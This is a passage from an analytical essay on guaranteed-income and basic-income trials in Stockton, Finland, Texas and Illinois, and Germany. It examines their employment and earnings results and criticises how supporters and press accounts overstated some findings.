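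West and Castro regard the lack of a significant difference as important evidence against the fear that cash makes people unproductive. Tubbs told CalMatters, "People did not stop working." The trial makes a mass departure from work unlikely, if the people who did not answer resembled those who did. But it can't rule out a fall of several percentage points in full-time work, which would matter a great deal in a national programme.

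### How supporters and critics described the trial

West and colleagues did not test the first-year employment figures for statistical significance, and they warned that the findings could not indicate wider labour-market trends. Yet in their summary they listed as a key finding that cash had "enabled recipients to find full-time employment". SEED went further in its press release, saying that guaranteed income "drastically improves job prospects".

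The claim became stronger as others repeated it. A week later, the Economic Security Project wrote in *Stockton's Guaranteed Income Program Pays Off* (2021) that recipients were "more than twice as likely to find full-time employment". CBS News reported that recipients had moved from part-time to full-time work at more than twice the rate of the control group, but the published figures do not show how many of the new full-time workers had worked part time before. The opening sentence of AP's *Employment rose among those in free money experiment, study shows* could even be read to mean that all 125 recipients had found full-time jobs.

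The final results did little to change this. Evidence for Action, which funded the evaluation, published a fact sheet on them, *Guaranteed Income Improves Physical & Psychological Health*. Its first key takeaway is that the money "led to shifts from unemployed to employed". It mentions only later that the change was not statistically significant and includes people who became carers. CalMatters, by contrast, reported plainly that the effect on employment was not significant.

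The programme's web page, SEED's *Employment*, gives the first-year figures but not the final result. A Firefly Advocacy flyer hosted on the Minnesota House of Representatives website also cites Stockton as evidence that cash helps people find full-time work. In February 2026 the Economic Security Project wrote that participants in Stockton, Los Angeles and Oakland had found full-time jobs "at up to double the rate" of the control groups.

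Stockton was an experiment because a lottery decided who received the payments. Law & Liberty's *Should We Trust the Latest Basic Income Experiment?* wrongly argues that it can hardly be called one because it involved only 125 people from poorer neighbourhoods. A trial's size and where it recruits don't determine whether it is an experiment. The article is more convincing when it points out that recipients knew the payments were temporary, and that $6,000 a year is not enough to live on.

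### What the interviews can add

The evaluators attributed the first-year rise in employment to cash giving people the time and security to look for better work, an explanation they based on interviews. They spoke briefly to 36 recipients at enrolment and held 50 longer interviews halfway through the first year, 15 of them with people in the control group. They held another 19 in 2020 before the pandemic made it too difficult to continue.

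Some of the accounts are specific enough to be convincing. Kent quit his job before getting an internship, explaining that he had to pursue it in the mornings, when he was supposed to be at work. Chelsea, a single mother with a full-time job, had planned to spend the money on childcare, but her car broke down, and so did the replacement she had bought with borrowed money. She leased a third car to get to work and used the $500 towards the payments on the second and third.

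Accounts like Chelsea's are hard to connect to the employment figures. The money helped her keep a job she already had, so it would not have raised the share of recipients in full-time work. A man who chose the pseudonym Real Madrid used the payments to stay in college while he cared for his father and sister. That may lead to a better job one day, but it would not have added to full-time employment in the first year.

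For other recipients, the money made it easier to turn work down. Brendan said he would not put himself through minimum-wage work again. The $500 helped June give up paid work during the pandemic to supervise her four children's schooling and look after her sick father. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they could lower employment.

Interviews can reveal effects that a survey might not have asked about, but they cannot show how common those effects are. Kent also cannot know for certain that he would have missed the internship without the payments. Full-time employment rose in the control group too, so some people evidently found full-time jobs without the $500. The evaluators had spoken to people in both groups, but the first-year explanation drew only on interviews with recipients. They could have asked everyone in both groups how often they had passed up an interview or a course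 because they could not afford the time off. The answers would have shown whether the cash removed that obstacle for many people or only for a few.

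## Finland: replacing unemployment benefit with an unconditional payment

Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 avoided the main problems with the Stockton trial. It had 2,000 recipients instead of about 100, participation was mandatory, and researchers tracked employment through government registers, so the employment results didn't depend on who answered a survey. But while SEED added $500 a month to whatever people already had, the Finnish government replaced people's unemployment benefit with an unconditional payment of about the same size, which they kept if they found a job.

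### Who took part

Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's centre-right government wanted to know whether an unconditional payment would encourage unemployed people to work. Kela, the national social insurance institution, listed the people aged 25 to 58 who had received minimum unemployment benefit in November 2016. It then chose 2,000 of them by lottery to receive €560 a month, tax-free, for two years. The other 173,222 stayed on ordinary benefits and became the control group. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) compared the two groups using official records of job contracts, taxes and benefits.

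Minimum unemployment benefit goes to people who have little recent work, have used up their earnings-related benefit or never joined an unemployment fund. Many struggle to find jobs. About a third had only a basic education, a quarter had a foreign first language, and one in six had a medical condition that hurt their job prospects. Ylikännö and Kangas report in *Basic income and employment* that 76% had been unemployed for more than one of the previous two years.

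Parliament made participation compulsory by law. The results therefore apply to everyone on this benefit, unlike Stockton's, which cover only people willing to answer an invitation.

The planners had wanted to include people with jobs. In *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*, Kangas recalls that they proposed payments of €550, €600 and €700, each with its own tax rate, and separate samples of low earners and self-employed people. But the tax authority was about to overhaul its registers and withdrew, the finance ministry refused to pay for extra staff, and the government insisted on starting in January 2017. Kela already had unemployed people's details and bank accounts on file, so the trial included only unemployed people.

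Choosing people who were already on unemployment benefit also saved money. Paying €560 a month to 2,000 people for 24 months costs about €27 million, but the trial had a budget of €20 million. While recipients were out of work, Kela could pay them from the money it would have spent on their benefits anyway.

### A bigger reward for taking a job

The minimum unemployment benefit was €697 a month before tax and about €558 after the standard 20% deduction, so a childless person who stayed out of work was hardly any better off with the €560 basic income.

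The two groups' payments differed once someone found a job. People in the control group could earn €300 a month without losing any benefit, but each further euro of earnings reduced it by 50 cents. The benefit ran out at earnings of about €1,700 (300 + 697/0.5). Many people also lost housing benefit as they earned more, and they paid income tax. Basic income recipients faced the same tax and housing benefit rules but kept the whole €560.

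The participation tax rate combines all these losses into one figure, the share of gross pay that a person loses by taking a job. Verho and colleagues simulated it for the people in the target group. The table shows the averages for a part-time job paying €1,000 a month and a low-paid full-time job, such as cleaning, paying €2,000.

| Monthly wage | Rate for controls | Rate for recipients | Controls' gain from working | Recipients' gain from working |
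|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 53.1% | 41.3% | €469 | €587 |
| €2,000 | 65.5% | 42.5% | €690 | €1,150 |

A full-time job was worth €460 a month more to a recipient than to someone in the control group. A part-time job was worth only €118 more, because people in the control group could keep about half of their unemployment benefit while working part-time. The payment therefore encouraged full-time work most, but many long-term unemployed people had little chance of getting a full-time job.

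Recipients also no longer had to look for work, agree a plan with an employment adviser or attend training to receive the €560. The bigger reward for working should encourage people to take jobs, while the end of the conditions might lead some to stop looking. Kangas acknowledges that a trial with only one version of the payment cannot separate these two effects.

Most recipients in the Finnish trial were out of work and had about the same income as before, so the trial did not test how people behave when they have more to live on. Only those who found jobs became noticeably richer. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, 2026) puts their advantage over the control group at €5,900 a year.

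### Why parents still followed the benefit rules

For parents, the payment was not fully unconditional. Unemployment benefit includes a supplement of €5.28 a day for one child, rising to €10 for three or more, which made a parent's benefit 16% to 31% higher than the basic amount. The €560 payment did not include this supplement, and parents could claim the difference only if they registered as jobseekers and followed the ordinary rules.

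This affected 42% of recipients. A mother of one who ignored the rules would have kept her €560 but lost about €113 a month before tax. She stood to lose less than a mother in the control group, who could lose the whole benefit, but she still had a reason to attend her appointments.

### What happened to employment and earnings

Verho and colleagues had named days in employment as their main outcome before the results came in. They found almost no change in the first year and a small increase in the second.

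| | Controls, 2017 | Effect in 2017 (95% interval) | Controls, 2018 | Effect in 2018 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in employment | 49 | +1.5 (−2.3 to +5.4) | 77 | +6.6 (+1.3 to +11.9) |
| Annual earnings | €4,251 | +€9 (−€276 to +€294) | €6,715 | +€295 (−€117 to +€707) |
| Days in employment programmes | 110 | −13 (−18 to −7) | 96 | −16 (−21 to −11) |
| Share with an employment plan | 70% | −5 points (−7 to −3) | 65% | −6 points (−8 to −4) |

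The first-year result is far more precise than any result from Stockton. If we convert days into the share of people with a job on an average day, the interval runs from −0.6 to +1.5 percentage points, compared with about −9 to +15 for full-time work in Stockton.

The control group worked little, however, so the Finnish interval is less narrow in percentage terms, running from a 5% fall in days worked to an 11% rise. The count also leaves out subsidised jobs and contracts that paid less than €23.74 a day. Including the low-paid contracts raises the first-year estimate to 3.3 days, though the interval still includes zero (−1.3 to +8.0).

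Verho and colleagues argue that even an 11% rise would be a weak response to such a large incentive. They compare it with the Self-Sufficiency Project, a 1990s Canadian trial that temporarily topped up the wages of long-term welfare recipients who took full-time work. Employment in that trial rose by 0.38% for each 1% increase in the share of pay that people kept. In Finland that share rose from 34.5% to 57.5%, an increase of 67%. The same response would have raised employment by about 25%, or 12 days a year, more than twice the top of the interval.

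The comparison shows that the Finnish recipients responded less, but it does not explain why. The Canadian project mostly enrolled single mothers and offered its largest subsidy for low-paid full-time jobs, whereas recipients in Finland had to earn at least €1,700 a month to get the full advantage. Larger financial incentives also have little effect on people whom no employer will hire.

### Why recipients kept using employment services

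Most recipients kept using employment services once they no longer had to, although some economists had expected people to avoid them. In 2017 recipients spent only 11% fewer days in employment programmes than the control group, and nearly two thirds still agreed an employment plan. *Results from the Finnish basic income experiment*, published by VATT, the state economic research institute where Verho and Hämäläinen work, took this as evidence that unemployed people do not see the services as a burden.

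They may have gone for the money as well as the services. Programmes paid €9 a day towards expenses, and some paid a further €4.74. Verho and colleagues calculate that such payments raised the average participant's unemployment benefit by about 14%. Parents would also have lost their child supplements if they had stopped claiming, but many childless recipients kept claiming too, so the supplements are only part of the explanation.

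Because recipients changed their use of services so little, Verho and colleagues doubt that removing the conditions cancelled out a large gain from the better incentives. Their view is reasonable, but the results by family type leave some room for doubt. Couples with children worked 8 more days in the first year and 14 more in the second, while childless recipients worked about as much as their counterparts in the control group. Childless people had the larger financial incentive but were free of the conditions. Perhaps some of them looked harder for work because of the incentive, while others looked less because they no longer had to.

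The pattern could also be due to chance. Only 532 recipients were in couples with children, and their first-year gain was not statistically significant. Other recipients with children, including single parents, worked slightly less than their counterparts in the first year, which does not fit the explanation. Hämäläinen and Verho (2022), in *Design and Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, likewise found improvements only for couples.

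Kela's telephone survey gave a misleading picture of employment, with a gain more than three times as large as in the registers. In the survey, 35% of recipients and 28% of controls said they had a job at the end of 2018. Ylikännö and Kangas report that the shares in the registers were 27% and 25%. The survey may have picked up some jobs that the registers missed, but only 31% of recipients and 20% of controls answered it, and people with jobs were probably more likely to answer, especially among recipients.

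### The rule change in the second year

On 1 January 2018 the government that had launched the trial tightened the rules for unemployment benefit, under a reform known as the activation model. According to an official evaluation, *Aktiivimallin vaikutukset työttömiin ja TE-toimistojen toimintaan* (Kyyrä, Naumanen and colleagues, 2019), in each three-month period unemployed people had to do at least 18 hours of paid work, spend five days in employment services or earn about €241 from a business. Those who did none of these lost 4.65% of their benefit for the next three months, or about €32 a month on the minimum benefit. More than a third of unemployed people had their benefit cut after the first period.

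The reform put more pressure on the control group, whose whole benefit was subject to the cut. Recipients could lose only part of any top-up they claimed, because the €560 was exempt. The two groups' employment rates were close throughout 2017. Once the reform began, the recipients' rate moved about 2 percentage points ahead and stayed there.

Because of the lottery, the two groups can still be compared fairly in 2018, but the 6.6 extra days measure the combined effect of the payment and of being largely exempt from the activation model. The payment's own effect was larger than 6.6 days if the threat of a benefit cut pushed people in the control group into jobs, and smaller if the reform kept them in programmes when they could have been looking for work.

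Hämäläinen and Verho (2020), in *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, think the reform lowered the control group's recorded employment. They point out that controls spent more time in programmes and more often took odd jobs that paid too little to count as employment. Later figures give this only limited support. When Verho and colleagues counted the low-paid jobs, the second-year employment gap grew to 7.9 days, but it should have shrunk if those jobs explained it. The difference in programme days widened by only about three days between 2017 and 2018.

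Other explanations are possible. The payment may have needed a year to take effect, since long-term unemployed people rarely find a job within weeks. Some of the change may also be due to chance, because the intervals for the two years overlap.

Researchers also cannot estimate the activation model's effect and subtract it. The reform applied to almost all unemployed people at once, when unemployment was falling anyway, and Kyyrä and colleagues could not find a suitable comparison group. They concluded that people used more services after the reform, but could not say clearly whether it had raised employment. A later government abolished the model from January 2020, as the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Activation model to be repealed at the beginning of 2020* (2019) announced.

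The official final results cover November 2017 to October 2018, a period the researchers chose before the trial to avoid the weeks when people were adjusting to the start or end of the payments. Recipients worked 6 days more than the control group in that period, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). Ten of the 12 months fell after the activation model was introduced. Hämäläinen and Verho therefore put the payment's effect at between 1.5 and 6 days a year, using the first-year estimate as the lower limit. Their range reflects uncertainty about the activation model but does not account for chance variation, so the true effect could lie outside it.

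### After the payments stopped

A temporary payment could still be worthwhile if it helped people find lasting jobs, so Salokangas and colleagues checked employment in registers up to 2020. During the trial, recipients were 2.8 percentage points more likely than controls to have a job at the end of the year (interval 1.0 to 4.6). In 2019 and 2020, they were 0.3 points less likely (interval −2.1 to +1.5).

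Any gain had therefore largely disappeared, though a lasting gain of about 1 point remains possible. Its disappearance does not show what caused it, because former recipients who were still unemployed lost both the extra incentive and the exemption when the payments ended. They went back to ordinary benefits and came fully under the activation model.

Former recipients also had incomes about €350 a year lower than the control group's in 2019 and 2020. Salokangas and colleagues offer no explanation. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, and because they studied several outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

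### Did the trial fail?

When the first results came out in February 2019, newspapers called the trial a failure. Ylikännö and Kangas quote one headline calling it the "last nail in the coffin of basic income". VATT used similar language about the published study in a 2021 press release, *The Finnish Basic Income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects*.

This is fair by the government's own standard. The government wanted to raise employment and offered an unusually large reward for taking a job, but employment barely changed in the only year without a competing explanation. Hämäläinen told the ministry that for some people on this benefit, the obstacles to work have nothing to do with bureaucracy or money. In the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*, the social policy professor Heikki Hiilamo draws the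 same lesson and advises supporters to stop promoting basic income as a way to improve incentives.

That advice is too broad if it covers everyone. In the trial, better incentives did little for participants, most of whom had been out of work for a long time. A skilled worker who had recently lost a job might respond differently, but would usually have been excluded from the trial because they received earnings-related benefit.

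Employment rose slightly in the second year, but nobody can show that the payment caused the increase. Other accounts are therefore too favourable. McKinsey's *An experiment to inform universal basic income*, for example, credits the payment with "a small increase in employment".

### Was it a test of basic income?

Some supporters of basic income rejected the trial before it began. A Left Alliance member of parliament said that it tested a partial basic income "in the same sense as a fork is a partial meal". She thought it was a reasonable employment experiment but had the wrong name.

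She was right that the trial left out much of the policy. The payment went only to unemployed people, lasted two years and was too small to replace housing benefit. Widerquist, whose verdict Kangas endorses, was more positive. He thought the trial was well designed to show how a small payment would affect people already on unemployment benefit, though it could not show how a large universal one would affect the whole population.

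The missing parts would probably not have produced a better employment result for this group, because a national scheme has to raise taxes. Kangas and his fellow planners simulated a national basic income of €550. With existing taxes, it would have left a shortfall of about €11 billion, a fifth of the state budget. Covering it would have required a flat tax of 43% on all other income.

With that tax, most of the extra incentive disappears. For a single adult who takes a €2,000 job, the participation tax rate would fall from 66.3% to 60.8%, making the job worth €110 a month more, compared with about €560 more in the trial. A €1,000 job would be worth less than under the existing system, because the rate would rise from 51.7% to 63.6%. A single parent of two would also gain less from a €2,000 job.

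So the trial gave recipients a much stronger incentive to work than a real basic income of this size could. If that incentive did not get many long-term unemployed people into jobs, a weaker one is unlikely to, unless a permanent payment changes behaviour in ways that a two-year payment does not.

### Did it show that free money does not make people idle?

Supporters also saw the results as encouraging. Ylikännö and Kangas call them positive "in a sense", because employment neither rose nor fell while recipients reported better wellbeing. If people who can refuse every job offer without losing their payment still work as much as others, the fear that a basic income makes people idle looks exaggerated.

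The result counts against the belief, held by many politicians, that unemployed people will stop trying to find work unless someone checks on them. Finland removed most of the checks for 2,000 people, and in the first year they worked at most about 2 days less than the control group, going by the lower end of the confidence interval. But they also had much more to gain from a job, which may have hidden a loss of effort, and many parents among them still had to meet the conditions. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if a government dropped the conditions and left the incentives unchanged.

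Hiilamo objects that the government did not set out to learn whether a guaranteed income reduces work, which would have required including freelancers and low-paid workers. Only about 8% of the control group had any work in November 2016, so there was little work for the payment to reduce. For people who already have jobs, the payment would have only an income effect, so some of them might work less.

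## Three-year payments in the United States and Germany: how much people cut back work

The Finnish trial did not show how people respond to a real rise in income. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, tested this in Texas and Illinois, where 1,000 people received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023 and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The payment did not shrink as wages rose, so the trial measured the effect of extra income almost in isolation.

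Sam Altman was one of the trial's private funders. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, the project grew out of his view that people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work. The researchers also had federal grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. A charity in each of the two states made the payments.

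### Two lotteries instead of one

The charities wrote to households in 19 counties around Dallas and Chicago, offering "$50 or more" a month. These letters brought in 87% of the participants, and most of the others saw an advertisement in a phone app for checking food stamp balances. Applicants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line.

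A first lottery chose 3,000 people from the eligible applicants. All of them began on $50 a month and answered monthly surveys, some for almost a year. A second lottery then raised the payments of a third of them to $1,000. The researchers knew by then who tended to skip surveys, so they could spread those people evenly between the two groups. Nobody had to decide whether to join a $1,000 scheme, so the trial avoided the refusals that affected the Stockton lottery.

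The $50 also gave the control group a reason to stay in touch. Vivalt and colleagues got answers from 97% of participants after about 18 months of payments and from 96% after about 30 months. Response rates in the two groups differed by 1.7 percentage points in the first survey and 3.2 in the second, compared with 35 points in Stockton after a year.

At the start, 58% of participants had a job and 57% had children at home. A third lived with a partner, and one in five had a bachelor's degree. Pathways to Work, a federal review of research on employment programmes, records that 32% had a disability. The average household had three members and an income of $29,900, which the payment raised by about 40%.

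People joined during the pandemic, when many had lost work, and employment then recovered in both groups. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that it rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% among controls. Looking only at recipients before and after would make it seem that the cash had raised employment by 14 points, when their employment rose by one point less than that of the controls.

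### Why surveys and payroll records disagree

The size of the gap depends on where the figures come from. The table shows the estimates in the January 2026 version of the study, which give the 30-month survey a weight of 70% and the 18-month survey 30%.

| Source | People | Controls with a job | Effect of the payment (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 2,962 | 74% | −2.3 | −4.7 to +0.1 |
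| Payroll records | 1,907 | 61% | −6.6 | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Both combined | 2,275 | 63% | −4.1 | −7.4 to −0.8 |

Payroll records miss some freelance and gig work, so fewer people in both groups appear to have a job. This does not explain why the payment seems to have a larger effect. That could happen if recipients moved from payroll jobs into informal work, but Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were no more likely than controls to report an informal job or gig work.

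Some recipients may also have told interviewers they were working when they were not. In a companion study, the researchers found that the payment made people value work more and think less of those who do not work, which might make it harder to admit to being jobless. The two sources also cover different people. About 1,100 of the 3,000 participants are missing from the payroll figures, mostly because they refused access or did not give a full social security number. Similar proportions were missing from each group, so the comparison is probably fair, but it may not hold for everyone in the trial. Some of the gap may be due to chance.

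The combined estimate uses payroll records for everyone the researchers could match, and survey answers for the 370 or so people who refused access to their records. It leaves out about 700 who agreed but could not be matched. Adding those who refused reduces the estimated fall in employment from 6.6 points to 4.1. They were a sixth of the combined sample, so they must have reported little or no fall, and perhaps a rise. If recipients do overstate their work in surveys, 4.1 points is too low.

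The researchers had planned in advance to prefer administrative data where they could get it. Under a strict reading of that plan, the main result would be 6.6 points. They instead chose the combined figure because it covers more people, and they considered this consistent with the spirit of the plan. The choice is reasonable, but the combined figure shows a smaller effect.

### How the headline result changed

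Many accounts of the trial still use figures from the first version of the paper.

| Version | Employment (points) | Individual income, per year | Individual earnings lost per dollar | Household earnings lost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | −2.0 | −$1,500 | at least 12 cents | at least 21 cents |
| By May 2025 | −3.9 | −$2,000 | | |
| September 2025 | −3.9 | −$1,800 | 16 cents | 29 cents |
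| January 2026 | −4.1 | −$1,800 | 16 cents | 28 cents |

In July 2024 Vivalt and colleagues reported that employment fell by 2 percentage points, close to what the surveys alone still show. In a version circulating in May 2025, the estimate was nearly twice as large. The September 2025 paper, which explains how they combined payroll and survey data, kept the higher figure. OpenResearch's website still says that recipients were about 2 points less likely to have a job. That is a fair summary of the surveys, but it leaves out the payroll records, which show a fall three times as large.

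### Sixteen cents on the dollar

The marginal propensity to earn is the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. Recipients got $950 a month more than controls, or $11,400 a year, and their own income from other sources was about $1,800 a year lower:

−1,800 / 11,400 ≈ −0.16.

Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was therefore 16 cents lower for each extra dollar they received. Household income was about $3,200 a year lower, or 28 cents per dollar. With the payments included, the average household was still about $8,200 a year better off.

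These figures are less exact than they look. When Vivalt and colleagues asked participants for their total individual income, recipients reported $2,400 less than controls. When they asked about each source of income separately, the difference was $1,400. Their preferred estimate of $1,800 combines a $1,600 fall in wages, based on payroll and survey data, with a fall of about $200 in income from self-employment, gig work and other sources. The interval for wages alone runs from a fall of about $3,300 to a gain of about $150.

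The household loss of $3,200 also depends on an assumption. Participants reported a single total for the whole household, which gave a loss of $4,300. The researchers thought this was too high, because the single question about individual income had also produced a larger loss than their preferred method. They therefore reduced the household loss by the same proportion, about a quarter. Without this adjustment, households earned 38 cents less for each dollar received.

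The calculation also assumes that people spent the whole payment as they received it, either on goods or on time off. If they saved some of it, the same drop in earnings is divided by a smaller amount of current income, so the earnings lost per dollar are higher. Vivalt and colleagues think recipients ended the three years between $2,000 poorer and $5,000 richer in net worth than controls. That implies a loss of 15 to 18 cents per dollar for individuals and 27 to 33 cents for households.

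Recipients appear to have saved little. A companion study that Miller lists in *New Research* estimates that they spent 44 to 55 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services, 21 to 26 cents on longer-lasting purchases, and almost nothing on paying down debt. Together with the 28 cents of lost household earnings, that accounts for roughly the whole dollar.

### A few people without jobs

According to the surveys, recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than controls (interval −2.5 to −0.1). Controls averaged 30 hours, counting people without a job as zero. Spread over five working days, the difference is about a quarter of an hour a day, which fits Santens's comparison to a longer lunch break, but few recipients can have cut back that way.

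People in the control group who had a job worked about 41 hours a week on average. The surveys suggest that 2.3 recipients in 100 had no job when they would otherwise have had one. That alone would lower average hours by 0.9 a week, about 70% of the reduction, and everyone else worked nearly as much as before.

Vivalt and colleagues think this is partly because many low-paid jobs do not let people choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of employed participants wanted more or fewer hours. Someone who can't ask for a four-day week may have to choose between working more hours than they want and not working at all.

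The researchers also checked which jobs people had left. Most of the effect came from people who no longer had a main job, and little came from people giving up a second or third one. This counts against the Economic Security Project's suggestion that recipients who work less have often dropped a second job or overtime, although that may be true of some people in smaller pilots.

### Partners cut back too

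Participants and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week than their counterparts in the control group (interval −4.0 to −1.0), so partners accounted for about 1.2 of those hours. A trial that followed only the recipients would have missed about half of the reduction. There was no sign of a change among participants' parents or adult children living in the household.

Vivalt and colleagues describe the partners' reduction as comparable to the participants' own, which is true when it is averaged over all participants. But only about a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, so the typical partner must have cut back by much more than 1.2 hours, perhaps by three or four. Partners' hours fell by about 11% and participants' by 4%.

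The result for partners' hours is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers had not planned to test it, and it is no longer significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they examined. It would make sense, though, if couples pooled the money and the partner had the more flexible job. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues found little change in how couples in the trial divided work or made decisions (*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, 2026).

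### The effect grew, then may have shrunk

After 18 months, recipients' wages were about $400 a year lower than the control group's (interval −$2,000 to +$1,200). After 30 months, they were about $2,500 lower (−$4,400 to −$500). The fall in employment grew from about 3 percentage points to 5 over the same period. If the payments had lasted only 18 months, the length SEED's organisers originally planned in Stockton, researchers would have found almost no loss of earnings.

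The two intervals overlap, so some of the growth could be chance. If it is real, people may be losing touch with the labour market the longer they are out of it, which would be worrying for a longer programme. Some may have gone back to college, but Vivalt and colleagues found too little extra study to explain most of the change. The economy may also have contributed. As jobs became plentiful in 2022, more people in the control group went back to work, while the payments let recipients take longer to do so.

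The gap in work between recipients and controls seems to have narrowed again towards the end of the payments, and in some of the last quarters it was no longer statistically significant. Recipients also did more to look for a job in the final year. After October 2023, payroll records still showed fewer recipients than controls in work, but the gap was smaller than during the programme and not statistically significant. This suggests that most people had not left work for good, though it does not rule out lasting harm to some.

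### Which people cut back most

The next table gives survey estimates for different kinds of participant.

| Group | Weekly hours | 95% interval | Employment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −2.2 | −3.9 to −0.4 | −5 |
| 30 and over | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.7 | +1 |
| No bachelor's degree | −2.1 | −3.6 to −0.7 | −4 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.2 | −2.4 to +2.0 | +1 |
| Texas | −1.6 | −3.4 to +0.2 | −4 |
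| Illinois | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 | −1 |

All of these comparisons are exploratory. The researchers planned the comparisons by age, education, sex and starting income, but only to look for patterns. They decided after the trial had begun to compare the two states, and to compare parents with non-parents. None of the effects on hours or employment in the table is statistically significant after their correction for multiple tests, and the intervals within each pair overlap.

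Younger people and those without a degree seem to have cut back more. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that older participants changed their labour supply very little. The data don't establish this, because the range of uncertainty for people over 30 includes a fall of nearly three hours a week. The researchers also suggest that some younger recipients may have worked less in order to study. People in their twenties did spend about half an hour more a week on college courses, but they worked about two hours less, and the increase in study could be due to chance.

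The states differ more in earnings than in employment. In the combined data, the loss of wages was $2,900 a year in Texas and only about $100 in Illinois. In the payroll records alone, employment fell by 7 points in Texas and 6 in Illinois. The cost of living was lower in Texas, so $1,000 bought more there. Texas also had less generous benefits, and faster job growth that may have made people more confident of finding another job if they left one. Any of these might matter, but the interval for the $2,800 gap in wages runs from about −$6,400 to +$700, so the gap may be due to chance.

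Parents appear to have cut back less. Households with children lost $3,000 a year in income and those without lost $6,300, again on the single-question measure, which the researchers think overstates the loss. Parents may have needed the money more, but they were also older on average, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

Whether poorer participants cut back less depends on how they were asked about their income. When interviewers added up each source of income, the estimated effect of the payment was a gain of $700 for participants below the poverty line and a loss of $2,400 for those above it. When participants gave a single figure, the estimated loss was larger for the poorer group ($3,400 against $2,100). Vivalt and colleagues conclude that better-off participants cut back more, and note that people recruited through the food stamp app, who were poorer, did not significantly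 reduce their work. But only about 360 people were recruited through the app, and the estimated change in their hours, though close to zero, had an interval of about 3.5 hours on either side.

### Longer searches, but no better jobs

Supporters hoped the payments would let people hold out for better work. The payments lengthened the average spell without a job by about 0.8 months, compared with 7.8 months in the control group. Recipients were more likely than controls to be looking for work and to have applied for a job recently, but they sent in about 0.8 fewer applications over three months, against a control average of 5.5, and went to fewer interviews.

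This could mean that recipients were choosier or that they tried less hard. A few of their answers suggest choosiness. For instance, they were more likely to insist on flexible hours or on work they found interesting, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Recipients also did not apply for noticeably different kinds of job.

If recipients were being choosy about jobs, they did not end up with better ones within three years. Vivalt and colleagues asked people with jobs about 35 features of their work, from training and benefits to discrimination and cancelled shifts, and found no overall improvement. Hourly pay was 13 cents lower for recipients, against a control average of $17.26, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than 58 cents, or about 3%. These comparisons cover only people who were working, so the average job among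 recipients should have looked better if those who left work had held the worst jobs, but it did not.

The money made people more interested in running a business. The share with a business idea rose by 4 percentage points from 58%, and recipients took more risk in an experiment with real money at stake. But the share who had ever started or helped to start a business hardly changed from 30%. The researchers can't rule out an increase of up to 2.5 points, and the estimates grew over time, so a longer study might find an effect. The businesses people described were modest, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block.

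Recipients were 4 percentage points more likely to report a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do, which may have directly reduced employment. This may be because they saw doctors more often and received more diagnoses, or because people without a job were more willing to describe themselves as disabled. The difference was no longer significant by the last survey.

### What economists had expected

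Before publishing, the researchers asked other people to predict the results. They wrote to 795 members of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of leading American economists, and 43 answered the questions about employment. Users of an online forecasting platform for social scientists also took part. The table compares the median forecast from everyone who replied with the result near the end of the trial.

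| Outcome | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job, in surveys | −0.5 points | −2.8 points |
| Hours worked per week | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Annual wages, in payroll records | no change | −$2,700 |
| Hourly pay | +$0.80 | −$0.20 |
| Share enrolled in college | +3.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Share looking for work | −2.8 points | +7.0 points |

Vivalt and colleagues consider the Bureau economists' forecasts fairly accurate on employment because they fall inside the confidence interval for the survey result, but the forecasts fall outside the intervals for the payroll records and the combined data. Most forecasters correctly predicted the direction of the effects on jobs and hours but underestimated their size. Their forecasts for pay and college were less accurate because, like campaigners, they expected gains that did not appear.

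### Germany: full-time workers who lived alone

A German trial that began a few months later appears to have found something different. Mein Grundeinkommen, a Berlin charity that supports basic income, paid about 120 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. A control group of about 1,580 received no basic income. Everyone was aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month.

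For *Basic income and labor supply* (2025), Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and used both surveys and administrative data. They first note that in models where people search for jobs and bargain with employers, a basic income can raise or lower employment, make jobs last longer or end sooner, and change how workers and employers share the value of a job. A worker with €1,200 coming in can more easily turn down a bad offer, which should lead to better terms. But an extra euro of pay also matters less to that worker, who may accept a lower wage for a more pleasant job, and only a trial can show which effect is larger.

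In the German trial, recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week on average, and the payment had no clear effect on whether people had a job. Recipients shifted slightly towards part-time work, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Do the two results conflict?

The German trial had so few recipients that it could easily have missed an effect as large as the American one. If 90% of the control group had a job and weekly hours had a standard deviation of 12, the 95% intervals would extend about 5.6 points either side of the employment estimate and 2.2 hours either side of the working-time estimate. Adjusting for people's earlier work would narrow both somewhat. Even if the German estimates were exactly zero, they would be compatible with the American falls of 4.1 points and 1.3 hours. The trial therefore doesn't support headlines saying that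 basic income does not make Germans work less.

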